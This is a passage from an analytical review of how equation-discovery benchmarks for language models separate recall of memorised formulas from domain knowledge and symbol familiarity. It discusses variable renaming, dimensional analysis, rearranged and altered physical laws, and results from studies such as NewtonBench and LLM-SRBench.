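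A lower score after rescaling could mean that the model has lost a clue to which law it is looking at, or that the new numbers are harder for it to work with. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, found the second effect in neural networks that learn to turn tables of numbers into formulas. These networks never see ordinary text, so they can't recognise a law by name. One of them, NeSymReS, recovered 31% of 144 benchmark formulas when the inputs covered the same range as its training data. Its success rate fell markedly when the data came from a smaller part of that range, and fell further when they came from outside it. PySR, which has no training data, stayed at roughly 45% throughout.

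Changing the range of the inputs affected results on even very simple formulas. For the force on a charge in an electric field, F = q·E, a network called E2E returned 0.998·q·E on data from its usual range. On data from outside that range, it returned 1.02·q·E + 0.014·q − 0.039·E, which predicts well near the data but has the wrong form. Scaling or shifting the inputs also lowered the networks' success on y = x².

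Language models differ from these networks in many ways, and a language model that fits constants with code should be less sensitive to the size of the numbers. But their training data also contains some kinds of numbers far more often than others. A modest factor such as 1.7 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since NeSymReS did worse even on data from within its training range.

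## Why a drop in score does not measure memorisation

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems with the original names and 50 after renaming. This drop does not show that the model had memorised 30 formulas, because renaming also removes domain knowledge that the names carry, such as the units and the equal roles of the two charges in Coulomb's law. And x0, x1, x2 and x3 may be harder to work with than q1, q2, epsilon and r, even for a model that knows what each symbol stands for.

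Renaming removes the cue for recall and the domain knowledge together, and it may add the difficulty of unfamiliar symbols. If these effects simply add up, then

drop in score = R + K + C

where R is the loss of recall, K is the loss of domain knowledge and C is the cost of the new symbols. The drop of 30 could be all recall, or it could be 25 points of lost knowledge and 5 points of awkward symbols with no recall at all. The total is the same either way.

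### Units almost determine Coulomb's law

The knowledge that renaming removes can be worth nearly as much as the formula. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, and checking this is called dimensional analysis. Suppose a model knows only that the force is some product of powers of the inputs:

F = k · q₁ᵃ · q₂ᵇ · εᶜ · rᵈ

where k is a plain number. The table gives the power of each base unit in each quantity.

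| Quantity | kilogram | metre | second | ampere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force F | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Charge q₁ or q₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Permittivity ε | −1 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| Distance r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has to balance. Among the inputs, only the permittivity contains kilograms, so −c = 1 and c = −1. Balancing the metres gives −3c + d = 1, so d = −2, the inverse square. Balancing the amperes gives a + b + 2c = 0, so a + b = 2. The seconds give the same condition.

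If the exponents are whole numbers from −2 to 2, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible products, and only three have the units of a force: q₁²/(εr²), q₁q₂/(εr²) and q₂²/(εr²). The two charges should play the same role, which leaves Coulomb's law. The model has used no data so far, and the optimiser only has to find k.

(Sums are still possible. The expression (q₁² + q₂²)/(εr²) also has the right units, so the data have to rule it out.)

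This example also shows how hard it is to separate knowledge from recall. The permittivity has peculiar units because physicists defined them to make Coulomb's law balance, so a model that is told those units has received part of the law. The SRSD version of the problem hides the permittivity in an unknown constant, which can have whatever units make the equation balance, so the units no longer determine the exponents.

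### Units help a program that has no memory

Tenachi and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps a program that can't recall anything. In their program, Φ-SO, an initially untrained neural network writes a formula one symbol at a time, and the program works out, where possible, which units the next symbol must have. If it has written v₀ + x/□, where v₀ is a speed and x is a length, the box must be a time, and the program blocks everything else. In an example with a handful of symbols, this rule cut the number of possible formulas for a speed from 268 to 6.

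On the Feynman benchmark, Φ-SO recovered 58.5% of the equations from noise-free data. DSR, a similar program that ignores units, recovered about 42%. The comparison isn't exact, because DSR tested at most half a million formulas per problem and Φ-SO tested up to a million. With 10% noise, Φ-SO still recovered more than 53%.

Tenachi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching off parts of Φ-SO and testing it on six laws from physics and astronomy, with five runs each. In some versions they also replaced the neural network with a random number generator.

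| Version of the program | Average recovery, six laws | Newton's law of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols, no units | 23% | 0% |
| Random symbols, wrong units blocked | 37% | 80% |
| Network, no units | 37% | 20% |
| Network, wrong units blocked | 63% | 100% |
| Network that also sees the units, wrong units blocked | 100% | 100% |

Random search found Newton's law of gravity in four runs out of five with the unit rule and in none without it. The program had the units of the gravitational constant, which, like those of permittivity, contain the inverse square. For the density of a dark matter halo, however, the rule reduced random search's success rate from 100% to 20%, because it also blocks steps on the way to a simple answer.

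When Φ-SO lost all information about units, its recovery rate fell from 100% to 37%. This drop is larger than most that testers have measured by hiding variable names from language models, and none of it can be due to lost recall. Hiding the names from a language model also hides the units, unless the prompt states them separately.

Variable names carry other hints too. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024), which introduced LaSR, reports a substantial drop in performance without variable names. It gives the example of a variable called θ, which suggests trying sines and cosines. This hint is useful for any formula that contains an angle, including unpublished ones.

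Names also help with data that are too new for a model to have memorised. Of the 20 datasets that Ma and colleagues used for numerical prediction, six were released after all five models had finished training. With five example rows, adding the names improved predictions in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. Since only seven didn't improve, the names helped in at least 23 of the 30 combinations that involved new datasets. The models may still have known published formulas from those fields.

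Part of the benefit of names comes from knowing what values are typical. When Ma and colleagues multiplied every column by an undisclosed factor but kept the names, the names raised R² by 0.234 instead of 0.343. A model that has learned roughly how strong concrete is can use that knowledge only if the numbers are in the expected units.

### The cost of unfamiliar symbols

To measure C, a tester has to change the symbols but keep their meanings. *PhysGym* lacks this combination, but *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 26 scientific equations. One of these gives a concentration from a mass, a molar mass and a volume. The model sets the values of the variables, receives the result and tries to work out the formula. The variables had either their usual abbreviations or the letters A, B and C, and the prompt either gave or omitted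 their full names.

| Model | Abbreviations, full names given | A, B, C, full names given | Abbreviations only | A, B, C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 of 26 | 21 | 22 | 15 |
| Qwen-32B | 24 | 19 | 20 | 14 |
| Vicuna-13B | 18 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

(The study tested seven models. For three of the others, the text of the paper and its table disagree about the results with abbreviations only.)

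In both of the first two columns, the model has the meaning of every variable, so it has the same domain knowledge. Yet all seven models solved fewer problems when the variables were named A, B and C. GPT-4o solved three fewer, Vicuna-13B solved twelve fewer, and Qwen-14B dropped from all 26 to 13.

These differences are an upper limit on C, because the usual abbreviations are also a cue for recall. Textbooks write the concentration formula as c = m/(MV), and a model given c, m, M and V may reproduce that formula from its training data. If the variables are renamed A, B and so on, the model first has to match them to the textbook symbols. The models tested are also old, and for GPT-4o a difference of three problems could easily be chance.

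GPT-4o's results also support the earlier suspicion that renaming matters less when the prompt describes the variables. After the abbreviations were replaced, it solved seven fewer problems without the full names and three fewer with them. Vicuna-13B showed the opposite pattern, but it solved so few problems without the full names that its score could not fall much further.

Evidence from mathematical proofs suggests that stronger models can deal with unfamiliar symbols by working for longer. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) used the Natural Number Game, a set of exercises that build up arithmetic from basic axioms in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Li's Obfuscated Natural Number Game garbles the names of all definitions and theorems with random characters. The 68 problems remain logically identical, so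 a proof of the original works for the garbled version once the names are changed to match.

Li tested five models at six levels of garbling, from none to completely random names, and asked for each proof five times. Accuracy changed significantly for GPT-4o (p = 0.02) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), and both did worse on the garbled problems. Accuracy did not change significantly for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, although GPT-5 was fairly close to significance (p = 0.09). All five models took significantly longer on the garbled problems.

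This task isn't equation discovery. It also doesn't isolate C, because a name like "add" tells the model that the order of the two numbers won't matter, and solutions to the original game are public. The extra time is hard to interpret, since random strings take more tokens to write than short words. But if the symbols slow the model down without making it less able, a tight token limit could still lower its score. In *PhysGym*, the model with the tightest limit also had the largest drop in problems solved when the names were removed.

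Li also found that partly garbled names sometimes lowered scores more than completely random ones, and suggests that the remaining fragments distract the model. Replacing only some of the names may therefore lower the score more than replacing them all.

### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

A tester can also try to remove recall while keeping the knowledge. *DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) tried this for causal discovery. In its method, GPT-5.2 reads the names and descriptions of the variables and drafts a diagram of which variables influence which. Statistical tests on the data are then used to check the draft for mistakes. The F1 score measures how well the arrows match those in the reference diagram, and 1 is a perfect match.

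To test whether the model had memorised the diagrams, KaPatel and colleagues renamed all variables X1, X2 and so on, reworded the descriptions and removed the dataset names. The prompt still explained what each variable meant, but it no longer resembled the original papers. On Fluxnet2015, a set of weather measurements with six variables, the average F1 over ten runs rose from 0.75 to 0.79. On computer monitoring data it stayed high in most cases (up to 0.88), but in two versions of one dataset it fell from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49. The scores for those two versions varied a lot between runs.

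So on most of these datasets the model didn't need the original wording, and the neutral symbols did little harm. This is consistent with other checks, in which the model couldn't complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind the datasets or name the right paper from a list of variables.

KaPatel and colleagues also removed the descriptions on a third dataset, a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, and F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. They take this as evidence against memorisation, because the published diagram uses the labels X1, X2 and so on, and a model that had memorised it could have reproduced it. That argument is weaker, since the labels X1 to X33 don't identify which diagram to recall.

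Rewording works when a model has memorised a particular text, but it would work badly for a famous formula such as Coulomb's law, because any description that keeps a variable's meaning will still prompt recall of the formula. A tester could replace "charge of the first particle" with "how strongly the first object responds to an electric field", but anyone who understands the new description will think of the same law.

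### A two-by-two design

Changing the law offers another way to separate them. An altered law is a known law that the tester has changed on purpose, as in NewtonBench, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues describe, where gravity falls off with r¹·⁵ in place of r². A remembered formula is then wrong, but much of the domain knowledge still applies. The tester runs both versions of the law, each with names shown and with names hidden. Here is an example with invented numbers, in percent of problems solved:

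| | Real law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 80 | 55 |
| Names hidden | 50 | 45 |
| Gain from names | 30 | 10 |

With the real law, the gain from names is R + K + C. With the altered law there is nothing useful to recall, so the gain should be K + C. Subtracting one from the other leaves R:

recall = [S(shown, real) − S(hidden, real)] − [S(shown, altered) − S(hidden, altered)]

where S is the score in each cell. In the example this gives (80 − 50) − (55 − 45) = 20. Recall would then account for 20 of the 30 points, and knowledge and symbols for the other 10.

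An estimate calculated from four scores is also less certain than any one of them. If each cell contained 100 different problems, the 95% margin of error would be about 19 points, so the true value could be from 1 to 39. Using the same problems with and without names, or repeating the runs, would narrow the margin.

The two scores with hidden names should also be close to each other. If the altered laws were so hard that the model solved only 3% of them without names, showing the names might help little, and the estimate of recall would then be too high.

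### Names can mislead when the law changes

The calculation assumes that names help as much with the altered law as with the real one. This is doubtful, because names can lead the model towards the textbook version. If names lower the score on altered laws by 8 points, the 55 in the table would have been 63 without that harm. The gain from knowledge and symbols would then be 18 points, and recall would account for only 12. The original estimate of 20 would have wrongly counted the 8 points of harm as recall.

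The two-input tests by Ma and colleagues also show how strongly variable names influence predictions. In the altered version of each formula, the two inputs swapped roles. A score of +1 means that the model's predictions follow the textbook roles, and −1 means that they follow the swapped ones. After five examples of the swapped version, the median score was −0.86 without names but only −0.24 with them, so the names made the models follow the examples less closely.

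These results fill three of the four cells. If each score measures agreement with the correct version of the law, the table looks like this:

| | Textbook roles | Swapped roles |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 0.89 (examples fit both versions) | 0.24 |
| Names hidden | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The top left cell isn't a proper match, because the examples there didn't show which input played which role. If we use it anyway, the formula gives (0.89 − 0.86) − (0.24 − 0.86) = 0.65. Recall can't have added 0.65 to the score on the real law, because the names raised that score by only 0.03, and would have raised it by only 0.14 even if the top left cell were a perfect 1. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the altered version, where the names lowered the score by 0.62.

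(That harm may itself come from recalling the textbook formula. But a tester usually wants to know how much recall raised the score on the real problems, and the harm doesn't answer that.)

The size of the error also depends on the model. Ma and colleagues calculated how much of each prediction came from the names and how much from the examples, on a scale where 0 means the names had no effect and 1 means the model ignored the examples. The five models ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. The formula would therefore make Gemini appear to memorise much more than DeepSeek, even if recall had helped both models equally on the real laws.

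The problem should be smaller in equation discovery. The influence of names fell towards zero as Ma and colleagues raised the number of contradicting examples to 20, and a typical equation-discovery task has far more rows than that. The models in their test also had to predict a number straight away, with no tools, whereas in a loop like LLM-SR's, a model that proposes the textbook formula gets a poor error score and can try another.

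A tester can estimate the harm by looking at the wrong answers. Suppose that on 100 altered problems the model gives the textbook formula eight times with names shown and never with names hidden. It might have failed some of those eight problems anyway, so giving the textbook formula lowered its score by at most 8 points, and recall accounts for between 12 and 20 points.

The choice of alteration matters as well. With an exponent of 1.5, Coulomb's law no longer has the units of a force unless the units of the permittivity change too. A model that checks units would reject the correct formula, and the estimate would count its good physics as recall. An alteration that keeps the units balanced avoids this, for example

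F = (q₁ + q₂)² / (16πεr²)

This agrees with Coulomb's law only when the two charges are equal. The two charges still play the same role in it, so most of what a physicist would expect from the names is still true.

A literature search found no equation-discovery study that tested all four combinations of shown or hidden names with real or altered laws. *PhysGym* and the ODEBench test by Abhyankar and colleagues compared shown and hidden names, but only on real laws. Huang and colleagues tested the same 118 research problems with real data and with altered laws, but they kept the scientific context in both and scored the two halves differently (by predictive fit and scientific validity in one, and by the structure of the formula in the other). Yao and colleagues compared shown and hidden names on synthetic problems, which is the closest match to the altered-law half. Results from different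 studies can't be combined to fill in the missing combinations, because the models, prompts and problems all differ.

### Whether prior knowledge should count

Even with a perfect estimate of R, researchers would still have to decide whether a test should reward K. They disagree about this, and they usually choose variable names based on what they want to measure.

Some researchers want to know whether a model can find a law in data. Abhyankar and colleagues argue that benchmarks without names measure this more faithfully, because the model can't rely on equations it already knows. Liu and colleagues removed the names and the physical background from their case study to exclude the influence of prior knowledge. Knežević and colleagues named their variables A, B and C in their main experiments for the same reason. Li argues more ambitiously that a system meant to explore an entirely new field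 of mathematics must be able to reason without familiar names, because such a field has none.

KaPatel and colleagues point out that experts use what they know to narrow down the possibilities before they look at the data, and that datasets with columns called X1 and X2 are unsuitable for testing a method that does the same. Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SR partly to make use of scientific knowledge. On their two oscillator problems, that knowledge mattered about as much as the model's ability to write formulas as code. Zhao and colleagues also use the model's knowledge on purpose. They accept that an exact match on a familiar equation can come from both search and memory, so they also report how well the formulas predict outside the range of the data.

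Hiding variable names makes sense when testing inference from data, as long as nobody treats the result as a prediction of how useful the model will be. In practice, a chemist who wants a formula for a reaction rate will tell the model which column is the temperature. Li's argument also applies poorly to physics, where even a new law usually connects quantities that already have names and units, just as Kepler knew that his tables described a planet's positions.

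But prior knowledge can also hinder discovery, as it did when astronomers before Kepler wrongly believed that orbits were made of circles. Ma and colleagues warn that a model with strong expectations may discount new observations that contradict them, and they suggest using models that rely less on names where such surprises are likely. Tenachi and colleagues see the same trade-off in their own program. Its network starts from scratch, so it has no bias towards known physics, but it also can't use the typical forms of known laws to choose between formulas that fit almost equally well.

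Both sides agree that reciting Coulomb's law is not a discovery. They disagree only about the other knowledge that renaming removes, so both should accept a test that keeps the original variable names but uses a law that appears in no textbook.

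## Changing the law instead of the names

A tester who wants to keep the variable names can change the formula instead, so that the memorised answer is wrong or incomplete. For example, solving Coulomb's law for the distance gives a formula that is still true but rarely appears in textbooks. Adding an invented term gives a law that a model can recall only in part, and changing the exponent makes the textbook version false. In each case the prompt can still say "charge" and "distance", so the model can use domain knowledge that renaming would keep it from using.

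### Rearranging a known law

Shojaee and colleagues built *LLM-SRBench* from rearranged laws and from laws with invented terms. The rearranged part, LSR-Transform, has 111 problems based on the 100 Feynman equations. One of those equations gives the average energy stored in a driven oscillator:

E = ¼·m·(ω² + ω₀²)·x²

Here m is the mass, ω the driving frequency, ω₀ the natural frequency and x the amplitude. To make a new problem, a program picks one of the inputs, such as the mass, and swaps it with the output. The energy column becomes an input and the mass column becomes the output. The program then solves the equation for the mass:

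m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)·x²)

A row with m = 2, ω = 1, ω₀ = 3 and x = 2 has an energy of 20. In the new problem, the solver receives the energy (20), ω = 1, ω₀ = 3 and x = 2, and has to return m = 2. The program drops rows for which the new formula is undefined, and GPT-4o writes a new description of the problem.

Swapping each input in turn produced 471 candidates. The program couldn't solve 53 of them, and Shojaee and colleagues discarded another 307 because their formulas were much longer than the originals, leaving 111. They also say they excluded every problem that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, could solve without data. But the first two steps account for all 360 removed candidates, and the same model still solved about four of the final 111 without data.

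Some of the new problems are questions an engineer might ask, such as how much mass an oscillator needs to store a given amount of energy. Others have no obvious physical purpose. In an example from Shojaee and colleagues, solving for an angular frequency gives the square root of a difference.

### Adding invented terms

For the other part, LSR-Synth, Shojaee and colleagues made 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Later papers, including *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026), count 129, with one more in physics. Yao and colleagues used these synthetic problems in their masking experiment.

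1. They chose a scientific setting, such as a chemical reaction or a damped oscillator.
2. GPT-4o listed terms that usually appear in equations for that setting, and then invented new ones.
3. A program combined known and invented terms and checked that a numerical solver could handle the result.
4. GPT-4o judged whether the equation was new for that setting.
5. The program generated 5,000 data points and held back the last 500 to test predictions outside the range of the rest.
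6. Two experts checked that the equations were plausible.

One of the chemistry problems describes how the concentration A of a substance changes:

dA/dt = −k·A + k_w·cos(log(A + 1))

The first term is ordinary first-order decay, which a model trained on some chemistry could write immediately. The second is invented, so the model has to find it from the data. The second term is also rather strange chemically, because when A is zero, the cosine equals 1 and the substance appears at the rate k_w with none of it there to react.

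Invented terms rule out recall of the whole formula, but the search can still be easy. In a later audit, Yao and colleagues found that a fixed list of terms, chosen without reading any names, covers a large share of these problems.

### Are the new problems harder because they are unfamiliar?

Shojaee and colleagues sampled formulas from Llama-3.1-8B for the Feynman problems and for both new sets. On the Feynman problems, the error dropped sharply within the first few iterations, and the model wrote far fewer formulas of the wrong form. They take this as a sign of memorisation. But error also falls quickly on easy equations, so these error curves have the same weakness as those in *LLM-SR*.

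Their comparison at equal complexity is more convincing. They measured complexity as the number of nodes in the formula's tree, counting every operation, variable and constant. Averaged over all methods and models, scores on LSR-Transform were well below those on Feynman equations of the same complexity, even for formulas with at most 15 nodes, so complexity can't explain the difference. Both sets also involve the same quantities and physics.

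Unfamiliarity is a likely reason, but equations of the same size can differ in difficulty. In the oscillator problem, rearranging the equation moves the sum ω² + ω₀² from a product into a denominator, which probably makes it harder to find by trial and error.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested three models with data-blind prompting, which gives them no measurements. On LSR-Transform, Llama-3.1-8B found the right form for 3.6% of the problems, GPT-3.5 for 2.1% and GPT-4o-mini for 7.2%. On LSR-Synth, all three scored zero, except that GPT-4o-mini scored 4.5% in physics. The best result with data was 31.5%, by LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini on LSR-Transform. These models could therefore solve few of the rearranged problems without measurements.

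The best score the paper gives for LSR-Synth, 28.1%, is LaSR's result on the 25 materials problems alone. When the four fields are weighted by their number of problems, the best combination of method and model (again LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini) found the right form for only about 13.5% of problems.

### Newer models can answer rearranged problems without data

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) repeated the data-blind test on LSR-Transform with five newer models. An appendix lists the new results beside the three original ones.

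| Model | Correct on LSR-Transform with no data |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.1% |
| o4-mini | 34.2% |
| Qwen-3-next | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30.6% |
| Nemotron-ultra-253b | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% |

GPT-4.1 solved 39 of the 111 LSR-Transform problems (35%) without seeing any measurements. That is four more than the best method in the original paper solved with data and about a thousand model calls per problem. A score of 35% is therefore no longer evidence that a model can learn from measurements.

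The appendix prints o4-mini's answer to the oscillator problem. The model wrote down the kinetic energy and the energy stored in the spring, averaged both over one period to get E = ¼·m·x²·(ω² + ω₀²), and solved for m. Zheng and colleagues describe this as deducing the new law from memorised knowledge of the original.

That description may be too narrow. The model's answer contains a derivation that a physics student who had never seen the energy formula could have produced from the laws of springs. The model could also have remembered the formula and added a justification, and it's impossible to tell which from the text. In either case, rearranging a law only adds a step of algebra, which later models can handle even though those of 2024 could not.

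Results from Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. They measured the share of problems on which a formula's predictions were within 1% of the true values, ignoring the worst 5% of predictions. With Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model directly for a formula scored 34.2% on LSR-Transform, exactly the same as running the LLM-SR search. On LSR-Synth, the search averaged 24% across the four fields and direct requests about 8%. So feedback from the data helped with the invented terms but not with the rearranged laws. (The direct requests did far better than the original data-blind test of the same model, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues allowed more attempts or let the model see data.)

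### Scores on LLM-SRBench in 2026

Some researchers now use only LSR-Synth because, according to *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), rearranged equations may retain clues from training. *From Score to Diagnosis* also describes these equations as more open to memorisation.

The best recent scores on LSR-Synth look better by some measures than by others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, report the highest figures for numerical fit. Their system gives a small open-weight model a library of analysis tools, which GPT-5.5 had expanded by studying failed attempts. It solved 79.1% of the problems when every test prediction had to be within 1% of the true value, and 71.3% when the limit was 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the tools, since the same model solved almost nothing without them.

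Symbolic accuracy is far lower. The best system in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, from October 2026, found the right form for 12.66% of the problems. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the judge, reports single-digit percentages on *LLM-SRBench* for the methods it compared.

These figures come from different systems and judges, but the gap between fit and form also appears within single systems. In the original tests on materials problems, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini kept every prediction within 10% on 88% of the problems but found the right form on only 20%. Symbolic accuracy has shown little visible progress since the 13.5% of 2025. But the 12.66% comes from open-weight models, so it doesn't show what the strongest current models could do.

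### Editing the law itself

Zheng and colleagues started from 12 well-known laws and made the textbook version wrong. They treated each law as a tree and edited it, either by changing an operation (a multiplication might become an addition) or by changing a number such as an exponent. One or two edits to the original law gave an easy version, one or two more gave a medium version, and another one or two gave a hard version. Here are two of the three series for Coulomb's law, in which the constant k stands for 1/(4πε):

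| Version | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| Original | k·q₁q₂/r² | k·q₁q₂/r² |
| Easy | k′·q₁q₂/r³ | k′·q₁³q₂/r² |
| Medium | k′·q₁q₂(q₁ + q₂)/r² | k′·q₁³q₂²/r^2.5 |
| Hard | k′·q₁q₂(q₁ + q₂)/r^e | k′·q₁³q₂²/r^e |

(The e in the last row is the number 2.718…)

Most edits make the units inconsistent. With r³ in the denominator, the original constant would no longer give a result in units of force, so Zheng and colleagues change the constant's units from newton·metre²/coulomb² for k to newton·metre³/coulomb² for the new k′. The agent has to find the constant as part of the law, so it can't use the constant's units to rule out the altered formula or guess the exponent.

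Changing a law can make its units inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues state that all their laws have consistent units, but several of their altered versions of Fourier's law of heat conduction add an area to a temperature difference, and no choice of constant makes that sum meaningful.

Each of the 12 laws is altered in three series of three versions, which gives 108 altered laws. Each altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses values for the inputs and receives the law's output. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. For the speed of sound, for example, the agent sets the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, and receives the time an echo takes to return. It has to calculate the speed from the distance and time before it can look for the law. An agent can run up to 10 rounds of experiments, with up to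 20 sets of inputs in each.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models four times each. The table gives symbolic accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Model | Easy laws, simplest setting | Hard laws, simplest setting | Hard laws, most complex setting | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 83.3 | 29.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 66.7 | 13.9 | 65.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.0 | 47.2 | 2.8 | 47.5 |
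| GPT-4.1 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with a code tool | 59.7 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 16.1 |

Without data, no model got any of the altered laws right, as a test of inference requires. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored almost the same without data on the rearranged laws in LSR-Transform (35% and 34%), but with data, o4-mini's average on the altered laws was nine times GPT-4.1's. Knowing physics was enough for the rearranged laws, but the altered laws also require a model to infer a pattern from measurements. Much of GPT-4.1's difficulty was with arithmetic, since a code tool tripled its score on the easy laws.

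*NewtonBench* doesn't include the original laws as tasks, so its scores can't be used to measure how much recall would have helped. Measuring that would require the two-by-two design. Comparing scores across difficulty levels isn't enough, because harder laws are both further from the textbook versions and more complicated.

### Late 2026 results on altered laws

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, gave agents a running record of their hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. In *NewtonBench*, this raised symbolic accuracy by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative method with the same model. The agents could run the same experiments with either method, so the gain came from how they chose and used them.

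*Explore, Then Commit* (2026), another study based on *NewtonBench*, cautions that the scores rely on GPT-4.1 to judge whether two formulas are equivalent, not on a mathematical proof. In the *NewtonBench* paper, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 sampled pairs, so errors should be rare, but differences of a point or two between systems mean little.

In the altered-law half of their benchmark, Huang and colleagues let agents request new data from a simulator. They conclude that models can use memory to reproduce known laws but struggle to discover new structure. They also found that weaker models proposed laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. A model can therefore score low on an altered law because it failed to submit the best formula it had proposed.

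### When the names suggest the old law

Altered laws have a problem that renamed laws don't. The names still point to the textbook formula, which is now wrong. Zheng and colleagues print a case in which GPT-4.1, without a code tool, investigated an altered law of gravity:

F = 6.674 × 10⁻⁵ · m₁m₂ / r^1.5

The model set both masses to 2 and doubled the distance several times. The first two results were:

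| Distance | Measured force | Force under the formula it submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.34 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.42 × 10⁻⁵ |

Doubling the distance divided the force by 2.83, whereas an inverse-square law would have divided it by 4. The model still submitted an inverse-square law, which was wrong by a factor of two at the first distance and almost three at the second. With a code tool, the same model compared its prediction with the data, found that the ratio between them wasn't constant, tried 71 exponents and arrived at 1.5.

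In another case, the true law was Q = m·c^2.5·ΔT, where Q is heat, m the mass, c the specific heat and ΔT the temperature change. Gemini 2.5 Flash used code to test the textbook formula, Q = m·c·ΔT, and several variants with whole-number exponents, and the results ruled out all of them. It submitted the textbook formula anyway, describing it as "the most straightforward and universally recognized form of this law". In a run without the code tool, it found the exponent 2.5.

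Here the model submitted the textbook answer as a last resort after the search had failed, so such an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the names made the model ignore the data. With generic names, it might still have failed and submitted some other wrong formula. The examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

A related failure is to keep a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicts with it. Yu and colleagues sorted the failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on *NewtonBench* and a chemistry benchmark by type of error, and found this one in about a quarter of them. They don't separate textbook hypotheses from others. On *NewtonBench*, the most common error was a claim that the agent's own data didn't support.

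Running the same altered laws with generic symbols would directly measure how much the variable names bias a model toward the known law. If the score rises, the names were lowering it. As in Ma and colleagues' tests, the bias should weaken as data accumulate, and a *NewtonBench* agent can collect up to 200 data points.

The alterations also differ in how much domain knowledge still applies. When r³ replaces r² in Coulomb's law, the force still grows with each charge and weakens with distance. In the second series of the table above, the charges no longer play equal roles, so a model that assumes symmetry will search among the wrong equations. One altered gravity law has r² in the numerator, which makes gravity stronger as objects move apart.

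### Telling the model that physics may differ

Unless a model is told that the laws may have changed, "inverse square" is a sensible answer to a question about electric force. Centuries of experiments support it, and a few odd measurements would more likely come from a faulty instrument than from a new law. *NewtonBench* therefore tells every agent that the laws in its simulated universe may differ from ours. A closing reminder repeats this and adds that the difference may affect the constants, the form of the law and which factors matter.

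GPT-4.1 submitted the inverse-square law despite this warning, so the warning doesn't reliably prevent textbook answers. Every agent received it, so the scores can't show whether it helped.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing such a warning. They put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and changed one physical law in 14 of the 15 scenes. In one scene, a constant force drives a red ball north, and pushing any object switches the force off for a while. The models could move things and build instruments, but nobody told them there was anything to find. A report counted as a discovery only if it described the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments.

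GPT-6 Astra discovered the law in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an explicit task, a warning that laws might be altered, and a clue about the scene, it discovered the law in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%). The difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, the effect of the warning alone is unknown because the task and the clue were added at the same time.

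General instructions about names may have little effect. Ma and colleagues told models to treat the variable names as informative, which raised the median R² by only 0.014. The models were already using the names. An instruction to distrust them could work better, but in Guzmán Lorenzo's experiments with computer code, false names persisted even after an explicit warning.

A warning may also lead a model to discard knowledge that still holds, such as the equal roles of the two charges. Comparisons of real and altered laws should therefore use the same warning for both, because different prompt wording could change the results in a way that would be mistaken for an effect of recall.

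### New worlds and random formulas

*NewtonBench* changes the formula but still identifies the relevant quantities for the agent. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, object that it keeps the general family of each law, which leaves out the conceptual part of a discovery. This criticism fits a changed exponent, but it fits less well when a sum replaces a product of charges. *DiscoverPhysics* has 22 simulated worlds with more unusual physics, including forces that change over time and invisible particles that attract visible ones.

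In each *DiscoverPhysics* world, an agent places test particles, makes noisy observations of their paths, and submits both a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation. It receives the same warning as in *NewtonBench*. It passes only if its predictions are accurate and its explanation scores at least 90% on a rubric written by experts. The best of the 11 models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed on those with hidden structure, such as an unseen type of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

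This design makes it very hard to recall a complete answer, and it is closer to real research than a table with labelled columns. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have chosen poor experiments, misread noisy paths or never considered an invisible particle, and none of these has much to do with memorised formulas.

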